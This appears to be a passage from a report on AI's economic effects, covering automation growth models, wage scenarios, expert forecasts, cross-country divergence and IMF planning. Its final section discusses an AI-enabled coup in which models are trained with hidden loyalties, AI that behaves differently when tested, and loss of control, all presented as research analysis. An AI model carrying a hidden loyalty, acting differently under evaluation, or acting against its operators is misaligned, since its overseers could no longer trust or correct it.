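When *m* and *h* both equal 1, *Y* is 1. If machines then do 80% of tasks in unlimited quantity, the term *a*/*m* vanishes and *Y* = *h*/0.2. If the workers who still have tasks carry on as before and no displaced workers join them, *h* stays at 1 and output rises fivefold. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining fifth of tasks, each task has five times as many people, *h* becomes 5, and output rises 25-fold.

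Unlimited machine work at no cost would therefore make the economy 5 to 25 times larger. Most of the gain comes early. If workers do not move to other work, a tenfold increase in machine work multiplies output by 3.6, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by only 4.8. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude from this that growth will probably depend more on the share of tasks machines can do than on how well they do each one.

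The answer depends heavily on *s*. With 80% of tasks automated without limit, output rises by these multiples:

| Elasticity *s* | Labour stays where it was | All labour moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 625 | 3,125 |

Korinek and Suh use 0.5 in their main simulations and 0.2 in the illustration behind the tenfold figure. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same logic to research as well as production. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth slows in their model because the tasks left to people improve slowly and the automated ones cannot make up for them. If some steps of research stayed slow, they would limit AI's effect on its own development in much the same way.

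### When wages rise and when they collapse

In the 25-fold case, wages also rise 25-fold. Machines are so plentiful that their owners earn nothing from them, and the people doing the last fifth of the work receive all national income. This result is surprising if you expect automation to impoverish workers, and it depends entirely on assuming unlimited machines.

Korinek and Suh work out what happens when capital is limited. Measure capital *K* so that one unit can do as much of an automatable task as one worker, and let *L* be the number of workers. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine does, as long as

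*K*/*L* > *a*/(1−*a*)

When machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital per worker to keep wages above the cost of a machine doing the same work. At 90% it needs more than 9, and at 99% more than 99. With less capital, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so some people do the same tasks as machines, and employers won't pay them more than the machines cost. Wages start to fall even before this point, because displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks.

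So wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Let *d* be the rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear each year and *g* the rate at which capital can grow in the long run. If there is always a tail of harder tasks left for people, the outcomes are:

- if *d* is at most *g*(1−*s*), wages grow at *d*/(1−*s*) a year, so faster automation is good for workers;
- if *d* is above that but no higher than *g*, wages still grow, at (*g*−*d*)/*s* a year, and faster automation slows them down;
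- if *d* is above *g*, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there, and the labour share goes to zero.

With the paper's own parameters, *g* is 18% and *s* is 0.5. If 1% of the remaining tasks disappear each year, wages grow at 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries. Wages grow fastest, at 18%, if 9% of the remaining tasks disappear each year. They grow at 6% if 15% disappear, and collapse if 20% do. The 18% value for *g* follows from assuming that, once machines can do everything, they produce output worth half their own value each year. It is not an estimate of how fast real economies can grow.

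There may be no endless tail of harder tasks. The human brain is finite, and if machines can eventually match all of it, Korinek and Suh show that wages collapse however much people save and invest. On their parameters that means a fall of nearly two-thirds from the starting wage. They ran four simulations:

- a constant 1% of remaining tasks automated each year, in which output and wages both grow at about 2%;
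- full automation in 20 years, in which wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end while growth climbs to 18% a year;
- full automation in 5 years, in which the collapse comes after about three;
- a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks, in which wages collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

The burst deserves more attention because an official who saw wages plunge in the second year could not tell from wage data alone whether workers faced a decade of hardship or a permanent change, and the two call for very different policies.

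Unlike the models above, *GATE* (2025) projects when machines will be able to do more of the work. It ties the share of tasks that can be automated to the compute used to train AI, with full automation once that compute passes a set threshold. The threshold is an assumption, and changing it shifts the model's dates.

Korinek and Suh found that labour would stay scarce if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, even when machines could do them. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but it would reduce output by a growing amount. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages end up at the machine's level even if there are always some tasks that only people can do. When such a resource accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the otherwise benign simulation.

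The best-known objection is that technology creates new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks restore demand for labour, and the Panel notes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh reply that a new job is a new combination of old mental operations. Writing instructions for an AI system, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging. If machines can do each of those, they can do the new job. This reply seems right for AI that matches people at everything but is much weaker for less capable AI, and the historical record comes entirely from machines that fell well short of matching people.

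"Collapse" here also refers only to wages. The model has no unemployment, since everyone finds work at some wage, and its single typical household, which owns the capital as well as doing the work, gets richer while its wage falls. Most real households own little capital, so they would not gain in the same way.

Researchers take full automation seriously enough to have modelled it in detail. The IMF has used a milder scenario in a planning exercise, held with the University of Virginia in December 2025. The exercise assumed rapid progress in AI and compared uneven adoption with a "runaway diffusion" case, in which firms automate broadly and many workers lose their jobs early on.

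### Physical work as the limit

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, think physical tasks will hold back growth. They divide the economy into a part that produces intelligence (analysis, planning, design) and a part that acts on the world (building, moving, caring for people). AI can expand the first part as fast as computing power grows, but the second needs machinery, materials and workers, which grow far more slowly. Since each part needs the other, extra intelligence is worth less and less. A better plan for a house, for example, is of little use without the workers and materials to build it. They expect people to move from thinking jobs to physical ones, and their wages may rise for a while, then fall as more of them compete for physical work.

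The formula from the last section illustrates the limit. When half of all tasks are physical and *s* is 0.5, unlimited intelligence doubles output if physical workers carry on as before and quadruples it if everyone else joins them. Either would be an extraordinary boom for one generation, but far short of explosive growth.

Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants at the IMF's workshop named similar obstacles: energy and grid capacity, tasks that need a person to be physically present, and the trouble organisations have in coordinating change.

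How long the limit would last depends on robots. In Korinek and Suh's model, robots are capital, and an economy that can build enough of them has no separate physical limit except raw materials. AI might also help design better robots and factories. So the argument is convincing for the years when AI is ahead of robotics, as it is in 2026, but much weaker for the decades after that.

### What experts expected in early 2026

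Karger and colleagues wanted to separate how capable AI will become from how a given level of capability would affect the economy, two questions that most forecasts combine. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the team paid the experts and superforecasters by the hour and members of the public a flat fee.

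Everyone read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They then forecast the American economy with everything considered, and again on the assumption that each of the three descriptions came true. These were their medians with everything considered and under rapid progress:

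| Outcome | 2025 | 2030, all considered | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, all considered | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

AI experts expected rapid progress to have a larger effect, with growth of 5.3% a year and a labour share of 40% by 2050. Superforecasters expected growth of 4.0%. Even these growth rates are within or close to historical experience, since American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

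The median forecasts leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for 2050 under rapid progress, which gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work. That share was never close to that low in the historical data shown in the survey.

There are reasons to treat the survey with some care. The team contacted 4,866 experts and 147 finished. The economists who finished were younger and more European than those invited, and only two of the final 69 came from the famous names the team had sought out. Reweighting for experience and region changed the results little. Participants also saw charts of past data, which may have kept their answers close to the past. By the time the survey closed, the best models had roughly reached the software benchmark in its description of slow progress.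 A separate panel polled that February gave rapid progress a higher probability, though its economic forecasts were hardly different.

### Why people who agree about AI disagree about growth

The rapid scenario is close to full automation. For such a world, the economists' median forecast is growth of 3.5% a year, while growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations reaches 18%. So the disagreement is partly about how much growth a given level of AI capability would produce.

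Karger and colleagues split the variation in economists' forecasts into three sources. For GDP growth in 2030, each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variation. Disagreement about what growth would be under a given level of AI capability accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how likely each level was accounted for just 0.3%. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 40% and disagreement about its capabilities for 0.2%. Tom Cunningham, an economist who compared forecasts in 2025, had concluded the opposite, that people disagree about AI's capabilities and not about its economic effects.

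The task model shows how this can happen. Two economists might agree that machines will do 80% of tasks without limit and that labour will stay where it was. One thinks *s* is 0.5, so output eventually rises to 5 times its starting level. The other thinks *s* is 0.2, so output rises to 1.5 times that level. If the change takes ten years, growth from this source is 17.5% a year in the first case and 4.1% in the second. If it takes thirty years, the rates are 5.5% and 1.4%. The highest forecast is about twelve times the lowest, even though the economists agree about the technology.

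In their written reasons, the economists mostly favoured the slow end of the range. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to show up in productivity, and to shortages of power, chips and data centres. They also expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset some of the gains. The Panel describes a related pattern called the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend heavily on retraining, data and reorganisation, which produce nothing that statisticians count, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises. Weak figures today therefore don't show whether large gains will follow.

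Some of the disagreement that the survey attributes to economics may be about AI instead. Under the "rapid" description, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, and wages in the models depend heavily on how many tasks remain. With *s* at 0.5 and unlimited capital, the wage is 25 times its starting level when machines do 80% of tasks, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. At 100% it drops back to the level of a machine. An economist who expects the last 5% of tasks to resist automation and one who expects no tasks to resist it could both choose "rapid" and then give very different forecasts. Karger and colleagues accept that people may have read the descriptions differently but think the effect was small, because the written reasons looked consistent. That may be right for 2030 but is harder to believe for 2050, when the outcome could depend almost entirely on the last few per cent of tasks.

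### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment data have not yet helped settle these questions. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers saw little change. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found effects close to zero on hours, wages and hiring.

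The Panel presents this as a contrast between two countries, which is a little misleading. As Karger and colleagues explain, the Danish data show a similar fall among young workers in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found no link between that fall and whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, the fall would probably be largest in the firms that use it. It wasn't, so the cause may be something else, such as weaker demand in those industries or changes in the supply of graduates.

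The Danish result weakens the American one but doesn't refute it. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year, or because it has lost customers to a rival that already uses AI. Neither would show up as an effect of the firm's own adoption. But these are guesses, and the simpler reading is that AI explains only part of the decline, perhaps a small part.

Other American studies are also inconclusive. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable. Davis (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those sectors had not fallen.

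Work by Autor and Thompson, described by Barhoumi and colleagues, helps explain why employment can fall while wages hold steady or rise, which would be strange if AI simply reduced the demand for labour. When a machine takes over the simple part of a job, as proofreading software does, the remaining work requires more skill, so pay rises and fewer people have the job. The opposite happens when a machine takes over the expert part, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers. More people can then do the job, so employment rises and pay stagnates or falls. If AI is doing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners, we should expect fewer jobs and higher pay, which would hurt people seeking a first job more than those who already have one.

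These studies mostly cover a period when people used AI as a chatbot rather than as an agent that works alone for hours. Company announcements are a poor substitute for newer data, since some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The Panel wants national statistical offices to update their surveys and AI developers to give them access to usage data. With both, researchers could follow adoption, hiring and pay in the same firms over time, and in more countries than the few studied so far.

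## How gains and losses would divide between countries

Most of the models described so far concern a single economy, usually the American one. A country that buys its AI from abroad and earns foreign currency from clothing factories or call centres could fare quite differently. Economists call it divergence when poorer countries fall further behind richer ones. This can happen while every country gets richer, so people who seem to disagree about what AI will do for poorer countries may both be right. Divergence counts as a scenario taken seriously because researchers have modelled it in detail and IMF staff used it in a planning exercise in December 2025.

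### Four ways for countries to grow apart

Countries are not equally ready to use AI. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, against 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 89% of ten-year-olds could not read a simple text, and 32% of rural schools lacked regular electricity, without which even a free chatbot would be of little use.

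Ownership of models and compute is even more lopsided. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China, and only 10% is in the rest of the world. Catching up would be very expensive. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP. Ordinary data centres are somewhat less concentrated. According to World Bank figures quoted in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026), developing economies, including China, have just under a quarter of the world's capacity, while the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1%.

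The owners of the leading models collect a fee when firms in other countries use them. Developing countries also earn money from the AI supply chain, and supply about half of world exports of AI hardware, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia. But the work at the bottom of the chain pays badly. In 2023, some Kenyan workers who labelled training data for frontier models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

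Cheap labour may also stop attracting industry. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and workers earn $30 an hour in a rich country and $5 in a poor one. Making it in the poor country saves $250 in wages, more than the $40 that shipping and delays cost. If robots that cost the same everywhere cut the work to one hour, the wage saving drops to $25, which no longer covers the $40, and the factory makes more sense near its customers. The same applies to call centres and back offices, where software can replace workers sooner than robots can in factories.

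The evidence that AI has begun to move work back to rich countries is mixed. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but the World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and others that found no effect. The return of manufacturing to rich countries is still mostly a prediction.

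Finally, a country that buys AI but does not sell it can lose tax revenue. Suppose a firm pays $100 million in wages, which the government taxes at 20%, and then replaces the staff with a foreign AI service that costs $40 million. The government loses $20 million in income tax. If the firm keeps the $60 million it saves as profit, a 25% corporate tax recovers $15 million. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices instead, the government does not collect that $15 million, though sales taxes and taxes on the workers' next jobs would recover some of the loss. The $40 million becomes salaries and profits in the supplier's country, which can tax them.

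### A model of the gap

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates how unevenly the gains might fall. It uses an IMF model of the world economy in which regions trade, save and invest. The model divides each region's output into three sectors: industries especially exposed to AI, such as finance and computing; tradable goods, such as crops and cars; and non-tradable services, such as schooling and hospital care.

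The gain in productivity in each region is an input to the model and follows a simple rule:

gain in region = benchmark gain × (readiness × exposure in region) / (readiness × exposure in benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of workers whose occupations overlap heavily with what AI can do. Readiness is a score from an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can freely obtain AI technology and less if it cannot. The benchmark gains come from simulations for Britain. Applied to the United States, they imply that AI would raise total factor productivity by an extra 1.5% over ten years in a low case and 4.3% in a high one.

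The rule produces large differences. American non-tradable services have a readiness of 0.77 and an exposure of 0.67. In the low-income group the figures are 0.35 and 0.47, so its services get about a third of the American productivity gain. The difference in output is narrower:

| Region | Readiness | Extra GDP after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
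| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

China is ready for AI but gains less than the rich countries because much of its workforce is in manufacturing, where exposure to AI is lower. Cerutti and colleagues point out that this may underrate China's gains, since their measure covers workers but not AI's potential uses in robots and machines. The group averages also combine very different countries. Malaysia and Pakistan belong to the same group, but Malaysia's readiness is 0.63, almost level with China's, while Pakistan's is 0.37. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), a bulletin from the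 Bank for International Settlements, likewise finds wide variation among emerging economies and treats readiness as a key reason for it.

In a second scenario, trade restrictions halve the productivity gains of every emerging and low-income region except China. Output in those regions ends up about one percentage point lower than in the high case, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. In a third scenario, each poorer country becomes as prepared as the best-prepared country in its group, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

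The divergence between countries in these results is smaller than a first reading may suggest. In the high case, a country whose income is 5% of the American level would fall to 4.87% of that level after ten years of AI, if nothing else changed. That is a small loss compared with the ordinary difference in growth rates between countries.

However, the model captures mainly the first of the four channels. In the model, AI makes each sector more productive without replacing any workers, so cheap labour keeps its value and governments do not face a mass loss of taxable wages. No one owns firms abroad, so no profits go to foreign owners. The mark-up on AI-intensive products is set at 25% in the home market but at 5% or less on imports, which is a generous assumption about what foreign suppliers of AI would charge. These estimates therefore give little indication of how large the divergence would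 be if ownership, reshoring and tax mattered most.

In the model, AI makes the dollar fall in real terms. This is surprising because productivity gains usually push a country's currency up, since they come mainly in export industries. But many of the American gains from AI come in services that cannot be traded across borders, such as health care and education, and those services become cheaper. Rich countries' exports then become more competitive even in industries that AI has barely affected, which would hurt exporters in poorer countries.

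### The IMF's planning exercise

The exercise was part of a two-day workshop, and the IMF published the conclusions in April 2026. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts met behind closed doors for half a day. The outsiders came from the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation and several universities and think tanks, all in rich countries. The Windfall Trust, an outside organisation, helped write the scenarios.

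Everyone started from the same assumption that, by the early 2030s, AI would be able to do most cognitive and physical tasks at the level of a human expert, with robots doing the physical ones. Barhoumi and colleagues took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies. They acknowledged that it was much faster than the median economic forecast, but their aim was to prepare for an unusual event.

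The two scenarios differed in how quickly societies adopt AI. In the "baseline" case, strict licensing, job protection and public hostility slow adoption, and in 2027 investors lose patience with the returns from AI. In "runaway diffusion", governments do little to restrain AI, AI agents help spread it, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with no employees. Six groups of seven or eight people first worked out what would happen if policy stayed the same, and then discussed how governments might respond.

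| Topic | Slow, uneven adoption | Runaway adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Licences, unions and political influence protect older workers, and younger ones lose out | Wide displacement, much of it early |
| Migration | Displaced workers may move to countries that have not yet automated their tasks | Rich countries need fewer migrants and have more political reason to exclude them |
| Capital flows | Labour rules, energy rules and attitudes to AI still affect where money goes | Money leaves countries without clear rules, reliable power and access to data |
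| Prices | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall, with large changes in relative prices |
| Tax bases | Slow but lasting pressure | Income tax shrinks along with jobs and wages |
| Banks | Investors turn on AI firms that borrowed to build data centres | Households that lose their income default on loans |

The groups could not say whether prices would rise or fall because the pressures conflict. Automation pushes prices down because firms can produce more and people who lose their jobs buy less, but a rush to invest in machines and data centres pushes prices up. A central bank would also lose some of its usual indicators, since unemployment is a poor measure of spare capacity when machines do most of the work.

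The participants doubted that higher corporate taxes could replace the lost income tax revenue, because companies can move their profits and countries compete for them. They thought the problem would be worst for countries that mainly consume AI services. They preferred taxes on unusually high profits and on individuals' income from capital to a tax on robots. Either of these taxes would work better if countries coordinated.

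The conclusions about migration deserve more attention. Money that workers abroad send home is a major source of income for many poor countries, so a fall in migration could hurt even a country with no AI industry or call centres and hardly any exposure to AI. None of the index scores in the IMF model would reflect this.

Discussion on the workshop's first day raised another danger for poorer countries. If investors expect very fast growth, real interest rates can rise before the growth arrives, and governments with large debts have to pay more straight away. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, describe a similar sequence in a later IMF model. The better-prepared economies adopt AI early and gain at once, while the others adopt it later and at first face a higher cost of capital. The divergence is temporary in that model but may last a long time. Barhoumi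 and colleagues found little sign in current interest rates that investors expect such a boom soon.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

Half a day of discussion among 45 people produces expert judgement, not measurements. It can identify a mechanism that a finance ministry has overlooked, or two policies that would conflict, but not how likely a scenario is or how large an effect would be. The published note does not report how many participants agreed with each conclusion, and nobody may be quoted by name, so readers can't tell whether a point was widely shared or came from one persuasive person.

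Some of the conclusions were also built into the scenarios. The baseline case assumes that the gap in readiness between rich countries and most poorer ones persists, so the groups were largely working out the consequences of that assumption when they concluded that inequality between countries would widen. Their conclusion also does not independently confirm the Cerutti model, because one of that paper's authors presented the model on the first day and another helped to write the note.

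The more useful results were not already in the scenarios. Participants noticed, for instance, that rich countries might face stronger political resistance to AI because more of their workers are exposed to it, which could slow those countries down and narrow the gap with poorer ones. They also concluded that the IMF's regular reviews of the world economy should treat AI as a shock that affects countries unequally. The IMF can do this without knowing which scenario is right, for example by tracking AI adoption and tax receipts in countries that import most of their AI.

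### The case for catching up

The World Bank's August 2026 report makes the most detailed case that AI could help poorer countries. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The foreword instead gives "less than a tenth" and "more than a third", so the exact numbers warrant some caution. AI could also make workers more productive in 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries, not far below the 18.7% that the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives for richer ones.

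AI is also reaching lower-income countries sooner than earlier technologies did. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach them and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is still less than their share of the world's population, which is roughly three-quarters. Use by firms may be a better measure of adoption. In surveys across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Most used them for simple tasks such as searching, writing and translating.

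The best evidence comes from individual services. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week. After eight months they had gained nearly a year of extra learning, at about $5 a pupil. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images increased the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40%.

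Other results are less encouraging. An AI assistant for small businesses in Kenya helped only the owners who were already doing well, apparently because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. A medical tool in Nigeria ordered too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries. Good evidence is also far too scarce. Only 0.2% of the articles on AI in health care that the World Bank examined measured effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Even a successful pilot does not show that a health ministry could run the same service nationwide.

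Much of the disagreement comes from how to interpret poorer countries' low exposure to AI. These countries have fewer office jobs, so AI threatens fewer of their workers, which the World Bank counts as an advantage. In the Cerutti model, the same low exposure means smaller gains. But that model measures exposure by the jobs people already have, so it probably underestimates what AI could do where expertise is scarce. For example, a district with no radiologist has no exposure in radiology, although a program that reads scans might be more useful there than in a city with fifty specialists. Kenya's mobile payment service, M-Pesa, is a fair precedent because it spread widely among people whom banks had never served.

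Even so, poorer countries would catch up more slowly in the World Bank's own most optimistic scenario. In it, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. This shrinks developing economies' lead in growth from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so their output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of about 25. The report assigns these rates to the 2020s, which leaves little time for them to come true. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the Bank's optimistic scenarios from June 2026 place the boost in the 2030s.

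Timing could make matters worse, because in poorer countries disruption may come before the productivity gains. This warning comes from a background study for the World Bank's report, written jointly with the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, and described in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. A call centre's foreign clients can switch to AI in a few months, but a reliable electricity grid takes years to build. In India, generative AI has already reduced job postings in the most exposed white-collar occupations, especially entry-level ones. Few Indians do such work, but it is one of the main routes into the middle class.

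Present evidence suggests that AI can improve some services in poor countries at low cost, but that rich countries probably gain more. This evidence comes almost entirely from AI that assists people with narrow tasks. The catch-up argument is much weaker if machines can do most work of any kind, as in the IMF exercise, because having few office jobs would then protect nobody for long. A farmer who gets good advice by phone is better off today, but that advice would not make up for a son or daughter losing a factory job to a robot abroad.

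## Scenarios in which most people lose power

Someone who loses a job to a machine loses influence as well as income. Employers and governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and much of people's influence comes from being able to refuse. If AI could do the same work, the leaders of companies and states might no longer need them.

Researchers describe three scenarios in which most people lose power. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI in place of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. In gradual disempowerment, states and firms slowly stop depending on people and so stop serving them, without anyone seizing power. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' wishes on a scale too large for people to reverse.

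### A coup with few accomplices

In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this kind of safeguard. In outline, their scenario has these steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that a government needs from its officials, engineers and soldiers.
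2. A few people gain control of these systems. A head of state might insist on AI that obeys him personally, someone might secretly train a hidden loyalty into systems that others go on to use, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable models.
3. The group uses the systems to take power, or to keep it illegally, and nobody who objects is strong enough to stop them.

The more accomplices a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Unlike the officers, fifteen copies of one AI model will probably all obey or all refuse, so a great deal depends on how its developer trained that model.

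The first step is only partly complete. By late 2026 AI can do a large share of desk work, but robots cannot control a street or guard a prison. A coup by outsiders is therefore much less plausible today than a slow power grab by a sitting leader, who commands the police and mainly needs help with administration and surveillance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that AI already lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations person by person.

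Control by a few people is easier to imagine, because a few companies already make most of the decisions about safeguards and access. A hidden loyalty is more speculative but would be hard to rule out, because, as the Panel notes, models may recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently. One ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario is a corporate variant in which companies threaten to withdraw from Europe. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Silicon Blackmail". These companies have no army, but a state that cannot function without their services may have to give way.

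The Panel warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", which covers more than a coup. The General Assembly restricted the Panel to non-military matters, so the Panel cannot examine automated soldiers, on which the coup scenario partly depends. The main evidence that the coup scenario is taken seriously is that researchers have argued in detail that it could happen.

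The best reason to doubt that plotters could use AI to seize power is that a working democracy divides power. Courts, legislatures, regional governments and rival agencies each control some money or force, and plotters would have to overcome all of them before any could react. If these bodies use AI from different suppliers, the systems might also check one another. This argument is convincing for the next few years in countries with strong institutions. It is less convincing if the army, the police and the courts all buy the same model, or if one group has far better AI than everyone else, and it is weak where one party already controls the courts.

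A national government may be unwilling to protect itself because the safeguards would restrict the people who have to adopt them. Even a president who is not planning a coup may want military AI to follow orders without question, because that would make the army faster. Requiring human officers at every stage can also look like a military disadvantage if a rival country does not require them. Many governments could not check their systems properly even if they wanted to. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, according to the Panel, and their experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

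### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how most people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They think that economies and states serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. This dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

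Customers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and customers can pay mainly because they also do useful work. Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens. They have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even autocracies need people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders.

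The scenario begins when AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Households then earn less from wages, and governments collect less from taxing wages. Firms and states have less reason to invest in people, and those that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that do not. Companies that profit from automation use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

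Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in decisions. Elections continue, but AI systems advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents absolute disempowerment as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people being unable to afford to survive. The flowchart is useful for finding places to intervene, but it doesn't show how likely each step is.

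#### Does power really depend on being needed?

The scenario requires nearly complete automation. As long as people must still do a few essential tasks, those who do them could have a lot of bargaining power. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until machines can do almost everything, and then collapse. "Gradual disempowerment" might therefore be less gradual than the term suggests, because workers' bargaining power could look healthy until shortly before it disappears.

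The main evidence for what happens next comes from rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources rather than taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these governments can more easily ignore the public because they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to states that would tax AI instead of workers. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia better illustrates relative disempowerment, since many citizens live well but have little say in how the country is run.

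Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions could survive a change in the source of government revenue if they are already in place when it happens. But Norway has always needed its citizens' work, so its experience doesn't fully test whether democracy would survive if AI replaced that work.

Pensioners are perhaps a better counterexample. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work or fight, largely because retired people vote. If a group can keep its benefits through votes alone, the link between usefulness and influence is weaker than the scenario assumes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers also have reason to protect pensions, since they expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its people if almost none of them worked or fought.

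*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that companies which refuse to let AI guide decisions will lose to competitors that allow it, until replacing human managers seems inevitable even though nobody set out to give up authority. But within one country, a law can bind every firm at once, as laws against child labour do. Competition between countries is more worrying because no legislature can bind them all.

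#### Losing sight of what the machinery does

People can also lose influence because fewer of them understand how decisions are made. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) presents a formal model of specialisation and democratic accountability in which an organisation with limited AI capacity uses AI wherever it saves the most labour. Average understanding among the remaining staff rises if AI takes over the work of people who understand less than average, and falls if those people understand more than average.

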